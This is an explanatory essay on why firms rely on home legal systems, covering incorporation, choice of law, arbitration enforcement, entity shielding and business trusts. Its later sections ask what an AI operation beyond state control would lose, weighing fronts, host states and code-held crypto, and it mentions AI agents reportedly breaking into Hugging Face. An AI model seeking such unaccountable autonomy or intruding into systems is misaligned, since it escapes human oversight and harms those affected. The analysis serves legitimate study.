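# Why firms depend on home legal systems, and which legal services an AI operation beyond state control would lose

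## What a firm gets from a legal system

A home legal system is the state law and courts on which a firm relies for its existence, its contracts or the enforcement of its claims. It need not be the system of the country where the firm has its headquarters, and a large firm usually relies on several at once. Firms have become very mobile in other respects, opening factories on one continent, hiring managers on another and reporting profits on a third. Yet they register their companies in a small number of places, write many of their larger contracts under New York or English law, and go to state courts when a debtor refuses to pay. Lawyers and economists disagree about why. A newer question is which of these legal services AI systems would have to do without if they one day ran a business with no owner or operator whom a state could hold to account.

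Calder, a company invented for this example, builds industrial pumps and has its managers and main plant in Massachusetts. It has a Delaware charter, a $40 million bank loan under New York law, a contract for steel castings under English law with arbitration in London, and a factory abroad covered by an investment treaty.

### The charter

Calder begins with incorporation, the registration by which a state creates a company as a legal person. A legal person can own property, make contracts, and sue and be sued in its own name. Open Casebook's *The Delaware General Corporation Law* recounts that in the early United States, a state legislature had to adopt a law for each new corporation. Today, incorporating a company requires filing a form and paying a fee.

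The Delaware Code's *General Corporation Law* allows any person or firm to incorporate in Delaware, wherever the person lives or the firm is chartered. Calder's founder files a certificate that gives the company's name, the shares it may issue, her own name and address, and the address of a registered office in Delaware. A registered agent there accepts legal papers for the company. She may state the company's purpose as any lawful activity. By signing, she declares under penalty of perjury that the facts are true. The Secretary of State stamps the certificate "Filed", and Calder exists from that date. The founder may hold the first organising meeting outside Delaware.

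The filing gives Calder the powers that the Delaware Code lists for every corporation, including the power to own and pledge property "wherever situated", borrow money, go to court and do business outside Delaware. Calder will exist indefinitely unless its certificate sets an end date. Its owners also have limited liability, which means the company's creditors cannot reach their personal assets unless the certificate allows it or the owners become liable through their own conduct. Entity shielding protects the company's assets from its owners' personal creditors. If the founder defaults on her mortgage, the lender may go after her shares in Calder but cannot seize its pumps. Because this rule binds lenders who never dealt with Calder, a contract among its founders could hardly reproduce it.

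Outsiders also benefit. Under the same statute, a contract is not invalid merely because the corporation lacked the power to make it, so a bank that deals with Calder has little need to check its charter for hidden limits. The Delaware Code also allows anyone with a claim against Calder to start a lawsuit by delivering the papers to its registered agent. If Calder exceeds its powers, Delaware's Attorney General may ask a court to dissolve it or to stop the unauthorised business.

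### The loan

Calder then borrows $40 million to expand its plant. The loan agreement names New York law as its governing law, the law used to interpret the contract and decide disputes about it. It also names New York's courts as the forum, the court or arbitral tribunal that hears those disputes. A contract can pair the law of one place with a forum in another.

Neither choice requires Calder to have a plant or an office in New York. Under *Choice of law*, a section of the New York General Obligations Law, parties may choose the state's law for a transaction of $250,000 or more. A companion section, *Choice of forum*, allows suits in New York's courts against out-of-state companies, including Delaware corporations, on such contracts if the sum is at least $1 million and the company has agreed to the courts' jurisdiction. The choice-of-law section can override strong competing interests.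 Transnational Litigation Blog's *Anti-Comity and N.Y. General Obligations Law 5-1401* describes a case in which the court applied New York law even though it thought that doing so would violate a fundamental policy of Louisiana and that Louisiana had the materially greater interest. The court would have applied Louisiana law under the ordinary common-law test, but the statute had displaced that test.

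Suppose Calder stops paying. The bank sues, and a judge decides how much Calder owes. The judgment doesn't itself transfer any money, so if Calder still refuses to pay, the bank needs a public officer with the power to take money from an account or sell a machine. If the machine is in Massachusetts, the bank needs the help of Massachusetts authorities. In this last stage, called recognition and enforcement, a court accepts a judgment or award from elsewhere, and its officers seize assets to satisfy it.

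Calder benefits from this service even though the force is used against it, because being open to suit helps make a company creditworthy. The bank lent Calder $40 million partly because it could expect to collect. A borrower that no court could reach would have to offer something else, such as cash held by a third party or a much higher interest rate, and many lenders would turn it away.

### The castings

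The next contract is with a foundry in South Korea that supplies steel castings for Calder's pumps. The two companies choose English law, although neither is English and no casting will pass through England. They also agree to take disputes to arbitration, in which private decision-makers whom the parties appoint or accept give a binding ruling, called an award.

Their short contract sets a price for the first year but not the second, and it has no clause on quality. English law supplies the missing terms. Under the *Sale of Goods Act 1979*, a buyer must pay a reasonable price if neither the contract nor the parties' past dealings settle one. The seller implicitly promises that it has the right to sell the goods and that they match their description. A seller in business also promises satisfactory quality, meaning quality that a reasonable person would accept given the price and the description.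 If Calder told the foundry that its pumps would carry very hot liquids, the castings must be reasonably fit for that use, unless Calder did not rely on the foundry's skill or had no good reason to. Companies like these can generally agree on different terms, but the law covers the points they did not think of, or did not think worth a lawyer's time.

The law also sets the consequences of a breach. In England the promise of satisfactory quality is a "condition", and breach of a condition may entitle the buyer to reject the goods and treat the contract as over. A buyer that has already accepted the goods can normally claim only damages. So when the castings crack, Calder's remedies depend largely on whether it has accepted the batch, and the two companies can roughly work out their legal positions before anyone appoints an arbitrator.

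They fail to settle, and a tribunal in London awards Calder $3 million. London is the seat, the place whose law and courts supervise the arbitration, so the main body of the *Arbitration Act 1996* applies. English courts can, for instance, help secure the attendance of witnesses. The tribunal cannot enforce its own award and needs a court to put the state's power behind it. If the foundry has money in a London bank, Calder can ask an English court for permission under the Act to enforce the award "in the same manner as a judgment".

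If the foundry's assets are all in South Korea, Calder relies on the *1958 Convention on the Recognition and Enforcement of Foreign Arbitral Awards* (the New York Convention), a treaty South Korea has joined. Calder gives a Korean court certified copies of the award and the arbitration agreement, translated if necessary. The court must enforce the award unless one of a short list of objections succeeds, and it cannot impose substantially more onerous conditions than it does for domestic awards. The foundry might prove, for example, that it never received proper notice of the proceedings or that a party lacked the legal capacity to make the agreement. The New York Convention covers disputes between "persons, whether physical or legal", so a claimant's legal personality matters here as much as it did at the bank.

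Perhaps none of this happens and the foundry pays at once, because it fears that other pump makers will hear about the dispute and buy elsewhere. That would be private ordering, in which traders apply rules and sanctions themselves, without state courts. It is hard to tell from outside how much the foundry is motivated by concern for its reputation and how much by knowing that a court can enforce the award.

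### The factory abroad

Calder's last step is a factory in a country that has an investment treaty with the United States. An investment treaty lets investors from one state bring claims against the other. The country where the investment is located is called the host state.

Day to day, the factory depends on the host state's law, which records Calder's title to the land, licenses the plant and governs its dealings with local workers. The treaty matters when Calder's dispute is with the host state itself. If a new government takes the factory without compensation, Calder can sue in the local courts, but those courts belong to the state that took it. The treaty typically promises a claim before an international tribunal instead. The host state made that promise to the United States, and Calder can use it because it has US nationality. If the tribunal rules for Calder and the host state does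 not pay, Calder must again find assets and a court willing to let it take them.

### Which place is home

Calder's home now has at least four possible addresses.

Calder's charter comes from Delaware, but Delaware law governs only some of the company's affairs. Delaware's corporate law website gives the example of a Delaware company with mining operations in ten other states. Those states' laws and federal law govern the mining. Delaware law governs the duties that the directors owe to stockholders, and Delaware's courts can enforce them. Likewise, Calder follows Massachusetts rules when it runs a plant there, but a stockholder who accuses its directors of disloyalty relies on Delaware law.

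Calder's managers work in Massachusetts. That is its home in the everyday sense, and probably what a newspaper means by "a Massachusetts company", but it decides few of the questions above. New York and English law govern Calder's contracts, and the company can choose a different law for the next one. It cannot choose by contract who has power over its assets, which are mostly in Massachusetts and the host state. A clause choosing English law does not let an English court officer seize a factory abroad, because in practice that power belongs to whoever governs the place where the factory is.

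Desai (2009), in *The World Economy*, described firms that had begun to separate their headquarters functions in this way. He argued that a firm's legal home, financial home and home for managerial talent no longer needed to be in one place, and that the idea of firms as national actors was losing influence. Calder fits this description, but a firm that divides its home among several states still depends on them. Delaware, Massachusetts, New York, England and the host state each supply something that Calder uses.

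Shifting profits changes less than any of these moves. Suppose Calder sets up an Irish subsidiary, transfers its pump patents to it and pays it $10 million a year to use them. Calder's recorded profit falls by $10 million a year, and the subsidiary's rises by the same amount before its own costs. The group's tax bill may change a good deal, but Calder remains a Delaware corporation, the bank can still sue in New York, the foundry still owes castings of satisfactory quality, and the factory stays where it was. If anything, the group now depends on the law more, because the arrangement requires a second legal person, which a state had to create, and a contract between the two companies.

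The patents, however, have changed owner, unlike the profits, and the subsidiary never signed the loan. A careful bank would have forbidden the transfer or asked the subsidiary for a guarantee. Moving an asset may change what a creditor can seize, but it does not give Calder another way to borrow, settle a dispute or collect a debt.

### An AI operation in Calder's place

An AI operation beyond state control here means AI systems that run, earn and spend with no owner or operator whom a state can hold to account. This is narrower than the usual meaning of losing control of AI. The Hindustan Times article *‘Significant loss of control’* (2026) reports that a United Nations scientific panel uses "loss of control" for a situation in which humans cannot reliably direct, constrain or stop an autonomous system. The maker of such a system could still be fully answerable for it. When OpenAI's agents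 broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers store AI models, in July 2026, OpenAI could still be investigated, regulated or sued. A law scholar writing in Homeland Security News Wire's *The ‘War Games’ Problem* (2026) denies that such agents were beyond their makers' control at all. An operation beyond state control has no accountable company behind it, and it could be in one of three legal positions. It may have no legal person, so that nobody exists in law to sign for Calder's loan or collect Calder's award. It may act through a front, a person or company that holds rights in its own name for someone else. The front can then sign and sue, but the rights belong to the front. Or it may have a host state, which knowingly shelters the operation and could make its own registry and courts available to it.

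## Three explanations of why firms keep to a few legal systems

How much an AI operation would lose without a home legal system depends on why firms like Calder rely on one. Some scholars think firms have no alternative, because only a state can make rights that bind strangers. Others treat law as a product that states sell, so a firm needs some state but no particular one. A long line of research on how businesses behave suggests that traders keep most of their bargains for reasons that have little to do with courts.

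### Rights that bind strangers

Pistor (2019) argues in *The Code of Capital* that law gives selected assets the capacity to protect and produce private wealth. Lawyers do this by "coding" a plot of land, a debt or an idea for a drug, using contract, property, collateral, trust, company and bankruptcy law. The book's opening chapter, *Empire of Law*, lists four advantages the holder can gain. Priority ranks the holder's claim above other claims to the same asset. Durability makes the claim last, and universality makes it hold against everyone. Convertibility lets the holder exchange the asset for state money when private buyers have disappeared.

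Universality matters most for the question of dependence. A contract between Calder and its bank can settle what the two owe each other, but it cannot bind anyone else. Suppose Calder pledges machinery worth $20 million to the bank and then fails, owing the bank $40 million and its suppliers $20 million, with other assets worth $10 million. Under the usual ranking, the bank sells the machinery and keeps the $20 million. The bank and the suppliers, each still owed $20 million, then split the remaining $10 million equally. The suppliers end up with a quarter of what Calder owes them because of a pledge they never signed, and few of them would accept that voluntarily. Pistor argues that without an enforceable ranking, the first creditor to arrive would probably take everything.

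She accepts much of the argument that trade can manage without the state. If the world consisted only of simple deals between two parties, she writes, law would be trivial or even superfluous. Close-knit groups can also police themselves. Members help to enforce one another's claims because they expect to need the same help later, and they can shame or expel a cheat. But she thinks this works best when everyone has similar assets and interests. A small supplier with no collateral has little reason to defend the bank's first claim on Calder's machinery, because it will probably never hold such a claim itself.

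On this account, states give firms the freedom to choose among legal systems. Adam Smith thought that merchants preferred to invest near home partly because they knew the laws under which they would have to seek redress. Modern investors can use their chosen law abroad because most states recognise foreign contracts, companies and collateral and use their own officers to enforce them. Pistor finds that English and New York law dominate global finance. One state's backing is effective abroad only where other states honour it, as she makes clear in describing recognition. Her statement that the holder loses nothing by choosing a foreign law "as long as there is at least one state that is willing" to back it is therefore too generous when taken alone.

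If Pistor is right, an AI operation with no legal person would lose most of what Calder has. It could still make simple trades, such as paying in advance for computing time, and hold cryptocurrency, because whoever has the keys can move the coins whatever a court decides. But it could not enforce ownership of a building against a rival claimant, or take a pledge that a bankrupt customer's other creditors had to respect. A front could do both because it would be the legal owner. A host state could register the operation's property, but the registration would have little effect abroad if other states ignored it. Similarly, Pistor thinks digital code in general will get its greatest power from using law to protect private gains, not from replacing law.

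### Law as a product

Even if all of this is true, a firm may not be tied to any particular state. *The Market for Corporate Law Redux* (Romano, 2014) describes company law in the United States as a product. The individual states write it, not the federal government. Calder's directors answer to its stockholders under Delaware law because of the internal affairs doctrine, which lets a company buy another state's company law without moving there. The price is the franchise tax, which companies pay to the state that charters them.

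Lawyers have disagreed since the 1970s about whether this market produces good law. William Cary argued in 1974 that managers choose the state, so states write laws that favour managers over shareholders. He called this a race for the bottom. Ralph Winter replied in 1977 that a company under bad law would do worse for its investors. It would pay more for capital and its share price would fall, until it failed or a hostile bidder bought it and replaced the managers. Managers who want to keep their jobs should therefore choose law that shareholders like. Romano thinks the data mostly support Winter, though she doesn't claim the market is perfect.

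Both men assumed that a company could move its charter to another state without significant cost. If so, the company does not depend heavily on the state that charters it, though the state may depend quite heavily on its companies. According to Romano, Delaware drew an average of 17% of its tax revenue from incorporations between 1966 and 2000, and the share has been 20% or higher since 1992. She argues that this reliance works as a commitment, because companies know that a state that needs the money has a strong reason to keep its law up to date.

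Kahan and Kamar (2002), in *The Myth of State Competition in Corporate Law*, doubt that states compete much to charter firms. They argue that no state except Delaware stands to gain meaningful tax revenue or legal business from doing so. As further evidence, they note that other states have not copied Delaware's high fees and specialised court. Romano answers that the other states compete defensively. To keep local companies from leaving, they revise their statutes when Delaware changes its law or when local firms move there. Even potential competition could discipline Delaware if a new rival could enter the market cheaply.

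Her reply explains why legislatures keep rewriting their company law, but it describes a rather thin market. By her own account, most newly public American companies incorporate either in their home state or in Delaware, so a typical company chooses between two states rather than fifty.

The same idea extends well beyond charters. O'Hara and Ribstein (2000) argued that parties should be able to choose their governing law as far as practicable. Under their proposal, a state that wanted to protect its own regulatory interests would have to legislate explicitly on choice of law, and judges would no longer weigh states' interests case by case. Their book *The Law Market* treats law in general as something people and firms can shop for across borders. *Interesting New Book*, a blog post announcing it, reproduces the publisher's example of a Californian who incorporates her shipping business in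 Delaware, registers her ships in Panama and puts her earnings in a Cayman Islands trust, all without leaving California. O'Connor (2008), who has also published as O'Hara, presents the market for company law as a special application of this general market, contrary to the traditional view that companies should be treated separately.

*The Law Market* acknowledges that shopping for law limits governments' ability to enforce regulations and protect their citizens from harm. An AI operation looking for a legal home would test how much of that ability remains. It would need only one willing state, and a very small state could get as large a share of its revenue from fees as Delaware does by collecting a few tens of millions of dollars. The argument therefore implies that an AI operation will find a state to serve it.

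The purchase might not be worth much. Calder's Delaware charter is valuable because a New York court and a Korean foundry both treat Calder as a real company. Other states could pass laws refusing that treatment to an AI operation, and O'Hara and Ribstein's proposed scheme leaves them free to do so. The seller might also lose its ordinary customers if banks began to distrust every company on its register, and the fees from one AI operation might not cover the loss.

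### Bargains that firms keep without courts

In *Non-Contractual Relations in Business*, Macaulay (1963) asked when manufacturers use contract law. His interviews with 68 businessmen and lawyers from 43 companies and six law firms lasted from half an hour to six hours. All but two of the companies had plants in Wisconsin. Seventeen made machinery and none made food or textiles, so he warned that the sampling bias might be considerable. He used "contract" to mean both careful planning for what might go wrong and the use or threat of legal sanctions.

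He found that many firms planned their transactions in writing. Of about 1,200 manufacturers that answered a request for their business forms, 850 used standard printed terms. But the buyer's and seller's forms often contradicted each other. A buyer would send an order with its terms on the back, and the seller would return an acknowledgement with different ones. A clerk would check that the goods and the price matched and file both. Ten of the 12 purchasing agents he interviewed said that this happened frequently. A packaging manufacturer reviewed its orders for five days in four different years and found that it had failed to agree terms, or to form a contract at all, in 75% of the 1953 orders and 59.5% of the 1956 ones. These failures put the firm at risk because it could not salvage packaging once it had printed a customer's design on it.

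Firms were just as casual about the rights they did have. By law, a buyer who cancelled an order owed the seller its expenses so far and its lost profit. All ten purchasing agents Macaulay asked expected to cancel freely and pay only for major expenses such as scrapped steel. All 17 salespeople he asked said they often had to accept this. Only five of the 12 purchasing agents, and two of ten sales managers, had ever been in a contract dispute with lawyers negotiating on both sides. None had been through a trial. In the federal trial courts, private contract cases made up 2,779 of the 58,293 civil actions filed in fiscal year 1961, or just under 5%.

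The businessmen had other ways to protect themselves. A buyer could usually test a product against its specification, and could split its orders so that one late delivery did not stop the assembly line. Salesmen and purchasing agents had often dealt with each other for five to 25 years. Production staff lost their jobs if they defaulted too often, and people at trade association meetings gossiped about suppliers with unhappy customers. A lawsuit was expensive and tended to end the relationship.

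Klein (2013), in *ContractsProf Blog Symposium on Stuart Macaulay*, quotes the economist Oliver Williamson, who took such studies to support the view that private ordering settles more contractual disputes than the courts do. The interviews support his view, at least for manufacturers of this kind, but they do not establish that courts were unimportant. If everyone knows that a court would enforce a claim, most debtors will pay without a lawsuit, and Pistor makes this point about the threat of force. Macaulay noted that the parties' legal position can influence a negotiation even when nobody mentions it.

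His best evidence against that reading concerns requirements contracts, in which a seller agrees to supply as much as the buyer turns out to need. These were probably unenforceable in Wisconsin. Seven of the people he interviewed said their firms regularly used them there anyway, and none thought the lack of a legal sanction made any difference. Three of the seven were company lawyers who already knew the law. Fear of a suit on the contract can hardly explain why these firms kept their word. But they were still chartered companies in a state with working courts, and the interviews don't show how they would have behaved without charters or courts.

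The same firms turned to lawyers when more was at stake. The sale of the Empire State Building for $65 million involved 34 parties, more than 100 attorneys and a 400-page contract. Car dealers whose franchises had been cancelled sued the manufacturers because they had large losses and no future business to protect. Macaulay concluded that firms use contract when they think the gains outweigh the drawbacks. Some theorists make the stronger claim that trade needs no state. As Pistor summarises their position, a legal system can work without state force if a central authority gives binding interpretations of the rules and private parties enforce them.

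The private-ordering argument predicts that an AI operation would need few legal services. It could pay in advance or order in small batches, and sell work that customers can check on delivery. Its customers would come back if the work was good. But many of the sanctions in Wisconsin depended on personal ties and fears, and an AI operation has no salesman who fears for his job or has known the buyer for 20 years. It does have a reputation to lose, but if it can easily start again under a new name, a bad reputation won't do it much harm, and sensible customers will allow for that. It would probably do best in small, standard, repeated trades, and nothing in the interviews suggests that it could borrow $40 million.

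### Where the explanations disagree

These accounts overlap considerably. Pistor accepts that small groups can police themselves, Macaulay accepts that large and risky deals need lawyers, and every seller in Romano's market is a state. They differ on only a few questions, and existing evidence can help answer most of them.

One question is whether contracts can replace a charter. If founders could reproduce entity shielding by contract at an affordable cost, an AI operation without a legal person would lose much less than Pistor's argument implies.

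Another question is whether a chosen law is useful without courts. Calder and the foundry could consult English sales law to fill the gaps in their agreement even if no judge ever saw the agreement, and an AI operation could do the same for free. But if firms choose English law mainly for the courts that enforce it, naming it in a contract with an operation that nobody can sue would achieve little.

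Pistor treats arbitration and investment treaties as extensions of state power, since states sign the treaties and enforce the awards. Whether they could replace national courts depends largely on how often losing parties pay voluntarily, and on whether they would still pay if no court could force them to.

The Wisconsin manufacturers had often known each other for years and could still sue if things went badly enough. An AI operation would have neither advantage, so the relevant cases for judging how large trade can grow without courts are those in which merchants traded at a distance, for large sums, with no court to fall back on.

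Finally, the prediction that an AI operation will find a willing seller assumes that the operation can legally be a buyer. A state grants charters and property titles to legal persons, or to people who act for them. An AI operation would have to become a legal person itself or keep relying on a front. Even if one state agreed to register it, a court in New York or Seoul would still have to decide whether to recognize the registration.

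## Whether a company can be made by contract alone

Founders without a charter can get most of the benefit of limited liability through contracts. Each time the business borrows money or orders steel, the lender or supplier can agree to give up any claim on the owners' personal assets. Hansmann, Kraakman and Squire (2006), in *Law and the Rise of the Firm*, note that many English companies worked roughly this way before English law made limited liability the default. These companies put the word "limited" in their names and on their letterheads to warn outsiders that their agents had no authority to pledge the owners' personal assets. Such agreements don't bind people who have no contract with the business, such as a bystander injured by a bursting pump, but most of a business's creditors do have one.

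Entity shielding is much harder to arrange, because it has to bind the owners' personal creditors, who have no dealings with the business. Hansmann and Kraakman (2000), in *The Essential Role of Organizational Law*, argued that protection from these creditors is the only basic feature of a firm that contracts cannot feasibly supply. They use "organizational law" to mean the law of companies, partnerships, trusts and similar bodies. Ricks (2016), in *Organizational Law As Commitment Device*, calls this the dominant view among business law scholars but questions it.

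### Two hundred waivers

Suppose ten partners, each with 20 personal creditors, buy a pump-repair workshop in a country that has ordinary property and contract law but no organizational law. A steel supplier will deliver on credit only if it can count on being paid from the workshop's assets before those creditors. The partners therefore promise the supplier 200 waivers, one from each personal creditor.

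When a partner takes out a new credit card, the workshop needs a 201st waiver. If each partner acquires three new creditors a year, it needs 30 more every year, and if someone buys a partner's share, the buyer's creditors must sign waivers too. Each waiver also has to define which machines, stock and unpaid invoices belong to the business, and the creditor will probably want something in return for signing.

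Even if the paperwork were cheap, the partners would have a reason to cheat. Say a bank offers one of them a personal loan that costs $1,000 a year less if he doesn't ask for the waiver. Without the waiver, the workshop is a riskier borrower and pays $3,000 a year more in interest. His share of that is $300, so he comes out $700 ahead while the other nine lose $2,700 between them. Neither they nor the supplier can easily monitor his private borrowing. If the supplier finds out, it can sue him for breaking his promise, but by then he may have no money, and the promise gives the supplier no rights against the bank.

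This problem is milder for limited liability by contract. If the partners leave the protective clause out of a supply contract, all ten share both the added risk and the lower price. Hansmann and colleagues therefore think an individual partner has much less to gain by cheating.

### When one partner defaults

Suppose the workshop is worth $1.5 million as a running business but only $1 million if someone sells the machines one by one. It owes the steel supplier $1 million, which leaves the partners with $500,000, or $50,000 each. The supplier has waived any claim on their homes. One partner, Dana, defaults on a $100,000 personal loan and has nothing except her share of the workshop.

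Without entity shielding, Dana and the others are co-owners of some machines. Any co-owner can normally ask a court to divide or sell the property, and a co-owner's creditor can exercise that right in her place. The partners could agree never to divide the property, but Hansmann and Kraakman report that American courts enforce such agreements only for a limited time, and they doubt that one would bind a creditor at all. So Dana's lender forces a sale, which raises $1 million. The supplier collects $900,000 from the other nine shares. It and the lender are then each owed $100,000 and have equal claims on the $100,000 from Dana's share, so they get $50,000 each. The supplier has lost $50,000 because of a loan it knew nothing about, and nine partners who paid all their personal debts have lost $450,000.

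An ordinary American partnership has what Hansmann and colleagues call weak entity shielding, which puts the firm's creditors ahead of the partners' personal creditors. Under this rule, the supplier would collect its full $1 million from a sale and Dana's lender would get nothing. But the lender may still be able to force the sale, and the other partners, who have $450,000 to lose, might pay it a good deal not to. Courts know about this problem and generally break up a partnership for a partner's creditor only as a last resort.

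A company adds liquidation protection, which means a shareholder's creditor can take her shares but can't pull assets out of the business. If the partners had incorporated, Dana's lender would own a tenth of a working company. That stake would nominally be worth $50,000, the same amount the lender would have recovered by breaking up the workshop, and neither the supplier nor the other partners would have lost anything. But a minority stake in a small workshop is hard to sell, so the lender would probably get less than $50,000, and a careful lender would have charged Dana more for the loan.

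Hansmann and Kraakman expect the savings on business credit to outweigh such losses in most cases. Much of the saving comes from creditors having less to investigate. Hansmann and colleagues give the example of an imaginary medieval merchant who is a partner in a cloth business in Florence, a trading firm in Bruges and a bank in Rome. Without entity shielding, a Florentine who sells him wool on credit has to worry about all three, because creditors in Bruges and Rome could seize the cloth. With entity shielding, the wool seller can mostly judge the cloth business alone. But entity shielding also allows a debtor to move assets beyond the reach of people who have already lent to him, an abuse that Hansmann and colleagues count among its costs.

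To get around the waivers, the ten partners could transfer the workshop to a manager who promises by contract to run it for them. Dana's lender then can't seize the machines, because Dana no longer owns them, but the manager's creditors can. Contract therefore comes close to working only if the manager is rich enough. According to Hansmann and Kraakman, people in countries without trust law do use such arrangements, and they almost always choose a bank or a similar institution with enough safe assets that its insolvency is very unlikely.

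The partners could also pledge the machines to the workshop's creditors as collateral. When the 2000 article was published, American law required the filing for such a pledge to name every creditor it secured, so the partners would have had to file again whenever the workshop took on a supplier, an employee or a customer who paid in advance. A pledge also does not prevent a forced sale. Many small firms instead borrow almost everything from one bank that takes a claim on all their assets. If the firm fails, its smaller creditors often get little or nothing.

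### The business trust

English and American businesses found a better answer to the problem of the manager's creditors in the trust, which needed no charter. In a trust, a trustee legally owns property but must manage it for the benefit of others. Morley (2016), in *The Common Law Corporation*, argues from the history of business trusts that scholars have overrated the company, because trusts offered nearly everything that companies of the same period did, often more cheaply.

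His earliest example is a water company whose case reached the House of Lords in 1702. Thomas Houghton leased a water supply from the City of London and assigned the lease to four trustees, who divided the profits into 900 shares and offered them to the public at £10 each. The city had promised 19 tons of water an hour, but its pipe carried only six. Houghton and the trustees stopped paying rent, and the city sued the trustees. The trustees argued that the shareholders should pay instead, but the courts disagreed. The shareholders therefore had something very close to limited liability about a century before it became common in English corporations.

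Shielding was at least as strong. A 1677 statute let a beneficiary's creditors take his interest in a trust but not the property the trustees held. Dana's lender would have been in much the same position if the workshop had been a trust.

The most striking evidence comes from 1844, when Parliament first let English businesses incorporate by registering. New businesses above a certain size had to incorporate, but existing ones could choose. The registrar's first report covered 966 companies with more than 25 shareholders. Only 84 were clearly corporations, and Morley infers that the other 882 were probably trusts. Four of the 882 chose to incorporate. Morley accepts that the £5 fee, the compulsory auditor and the duty to name shareholders may have deterred some, but argues that incorporation cannot have been worth much if such modest burdens outweighed it.

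That inference is weaker for a modern charter. By his own account, registration under the English statutes did not bring limited liability until the mid-1850s, so the registration these businesses turned down was less valuable than a Delaware charter is today. American trusts are better evidence, because they remained common into the 1920s, long after any founder could incorporate. They were popular partly because state company laws imposed many restrictions, such as caps on capital and bans on owning land. But trusts did not provide limited liability in every state. Massachusetts and California protected a trust's shareholders as long as the trustees were in control, but courts in Texas, Florida, Kentucky and Louisiana refused to.

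All of this shows that a large business can manage without a charter, but not that it can manage with contracts alone. In the early 1300s, landowners who gave land to a trustee had only his promise to rely on, because the ordinary courts treated him as the full owner and let his creditors take the land. The Court of Chancery, a separate royal court, began to hold trustees to account in the 1390s. By the mid-1400s it had largely settled that a trustee's personal creditors could not take what he held for others, even though those creditors had not agreed to this. Morley credits the trust's success to judicial doctrine and says that owners cannot obtain entity shielding by contract alone. Hansmann and Kraakman count trust law as organizational law for the same reason.

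The two accounts therefore disagree about the company's place in history, but they agree that a business can do without a state registry, since founders can set up a trust privately and file nothing. They agree too that the business needs a court that will reject claims from people outside the contract. A trust also needs a trustee who can own property, so an AI operation with no legal person of its own could use a trust only through a front.

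### How a charter travels

Calder's shielding works only where courts recognize that Calder exists and was formed under Delaware law. Within the United States, the internal affairs doctrine provides much of this recognition. Under the doctrine, courts in every state apply the law of the chartering state to relations among a company's directors, officers and stockholders.

A Massachusetts judge who hears a stockholder's suit against Calder's directors applies Delaware law because Calder is incorporated in Delaware. If each state's courts applied their own state's law instead, the same board vote could be valid in Massachusetts and void in Illinois.

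Morley describes how many American states once imposed heavy restrictions on companies chartered elsewhere, which the Supreme Court mostly permitted until the 1910s. A business in a strict state often could not avoid its rules by incorporating in a lenient one, and many businesses chose a trust instead.

Today, a company that does business in another state mainly has to register there, appoint an agent to receive legal papers and pay fees. States commonly bar companies that fail to register from suing in their courts. New York's Business Corporation Law is typical. If Calder opens a repair shop in Buffalo without registering and a customer refuses to pay a $50,000 bill, Calder cannot pursue a lawsuit in New York's courts until it has registered and paid the fees, taxes and penalties it owes. Companies that only ship goods into a state generally don't have to register.

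Calder's contract with the Buffalo customer is valid even though Calder is unregistered. The customer can sue on it, and Calder can defend itself. Calder still exists, because its charter comes from Delaware, and its owners generally keep their limited liability. But an unregistered company loses the power to sue until it registers.

A Dutch company, Überseering BV, lost much more in Germany. In 1992 it hired a German builder, NCC, to do work on a property there, and it later sued over alleged defects. According to the legal publisher Mondaq, two German residents bought Überseering shortly before the suit and began to run it from Germany. NCC's lawyers argued that this had moved the company's seat, and the lower courts agreed.

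German courts followed the real seat doctrine, under which the law of the place where managers actually run a company decides whether it exists as a legal person. Because the courts placed Überseering's seat in Germany, they did not recognize its Dutch charter, and its new owners had not formed a German company in its place. Wymeersch (2003), in *The Transfer of the Company's Seat in European Company Law*, explains that the German rule kept such companies out of court until they incorporated again in Germany. Überseering therefore could not sue the builder in Germany, where the building stood, even though it was still a valid company in the Netherlands.

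Germany's highest civil court referred the question to the European Court of Justice, which ruled for the company in *Überseering* (2002). The court held, as Baelz and Baldwin (2002) summarise in *The End of the Real Seat Theory (Sitztheorie)*, that a member state may not deny legal capacity to a company because it has moved its central administration there from another member state. Doing so violates the freedom of establishment, the treaty right of firms from one EU country to set up in another. Germany had to recognise the legal capacity that Überseering had under Dutch law, including its capacity to sue.

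The company won because both countries had signed a treaty and accepted a court that could override the German rule. To win, a company from outside the European Union would need some other treaty or a more favorable local rule.

### What would count as shielding by contract or code

Hansmann and Kraakman's claim that entity shielding needs law can be tested fairly directly. The test requires a business that has many owners but is not organized as a company, partnership or trust, and an owner who goes bankrupt owing money to someone who never signed a waiver. If such creditors regularly tried to take the business's assets and failed, and no court had applied a special rule to stop them, the claim would be wrong.

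Clean examples of a company made by contract alone would be hard to find, because courts often apply organizational law to people who didn't ask for it. Morley describes English and American judges in the early nineteenth century who treated business arrangements as partnerships against the owners' wishes, mainly to make the owners liable for the debts. But a partnership also has weak entity shielding, so an unregistered business that survives an owner's bankruptcy may do so because of partnership law.

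Interest rates would also be evidence. If lenders charged an unregistered business no more than a similar registered company, and didn't raise the rate when one of its owners got into financial trouble, they would evidently trust whatever arrangement protected its assets. Software might make such an arrangement more practical by making waivers easier to arrange. Lenders could check a shared online register where borrowers record that their business assets are off limits. That would remove most of the paperwork, but Dana could still borrow from someone who ignores the register, and unless a law enforced it, that lender could seize the workshop.

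Code can do more for assets that exist only as code. The ten partners could put cryptocurrency under the control of a program that pays the steel supplier first and releases the rest only when seven partners approve. Dana's lender could not take the coins on its own, and the supplier would have priority without any waivers. The program would imitate a company's shielding fairly well for those coins, but it would not shield the lathes or the building. A court with power over the partners could also order them to approve a payment and punish them if they refused.

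The most persuasive evidence would be a case in which such a court tried and failed to reach the coins for a partner's personal creditor, while suppliers kept giving the business credit. The continued credit matters as much as the court's failure because entity shielding reserves assets for the firm's own creditors. If nobody can reach the coins, the supplier has no more reason to deliver steel on credit than if the partners owned nothing.

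## Whether firms stay in Delaware for its law or from habit

Calder could have taken its charter from any American state, and courts in the others would have recognized it. Most large companies choose Delaware. It is the legal home of 68.2% of the Fortune 500, the largest American companies by revenue, and of more than 2.28 million business entities in all, according to the *2025 Delaware Annual Report*. If these firms stay because Delaware's law is better, another state would have to match it to attract them. If they stay from habit, they may leave once they are annoyed enough, as firms have been since 2024.

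### What Delaware sells

Delaware's company statute mostly sets default rules that founders can change in the charter. Disputes about those rules go to the Court of Chancery, which inherited its role from the English court that first enforced trustees' duties. Judges who specialize in company disputes decide cases without juries and explain their decisions in long written opinions, so a lawyer advising Calder's board on a merger can usually find a case with similar facts. Foley & Lardner's *DExit One Year Later* puts Delaware decades ahead of Texas and Nevada in this body of case law. Several of the law firm's partners worked on the rival Texas statute, so it has little reason to exaggerate Delaware's lead.

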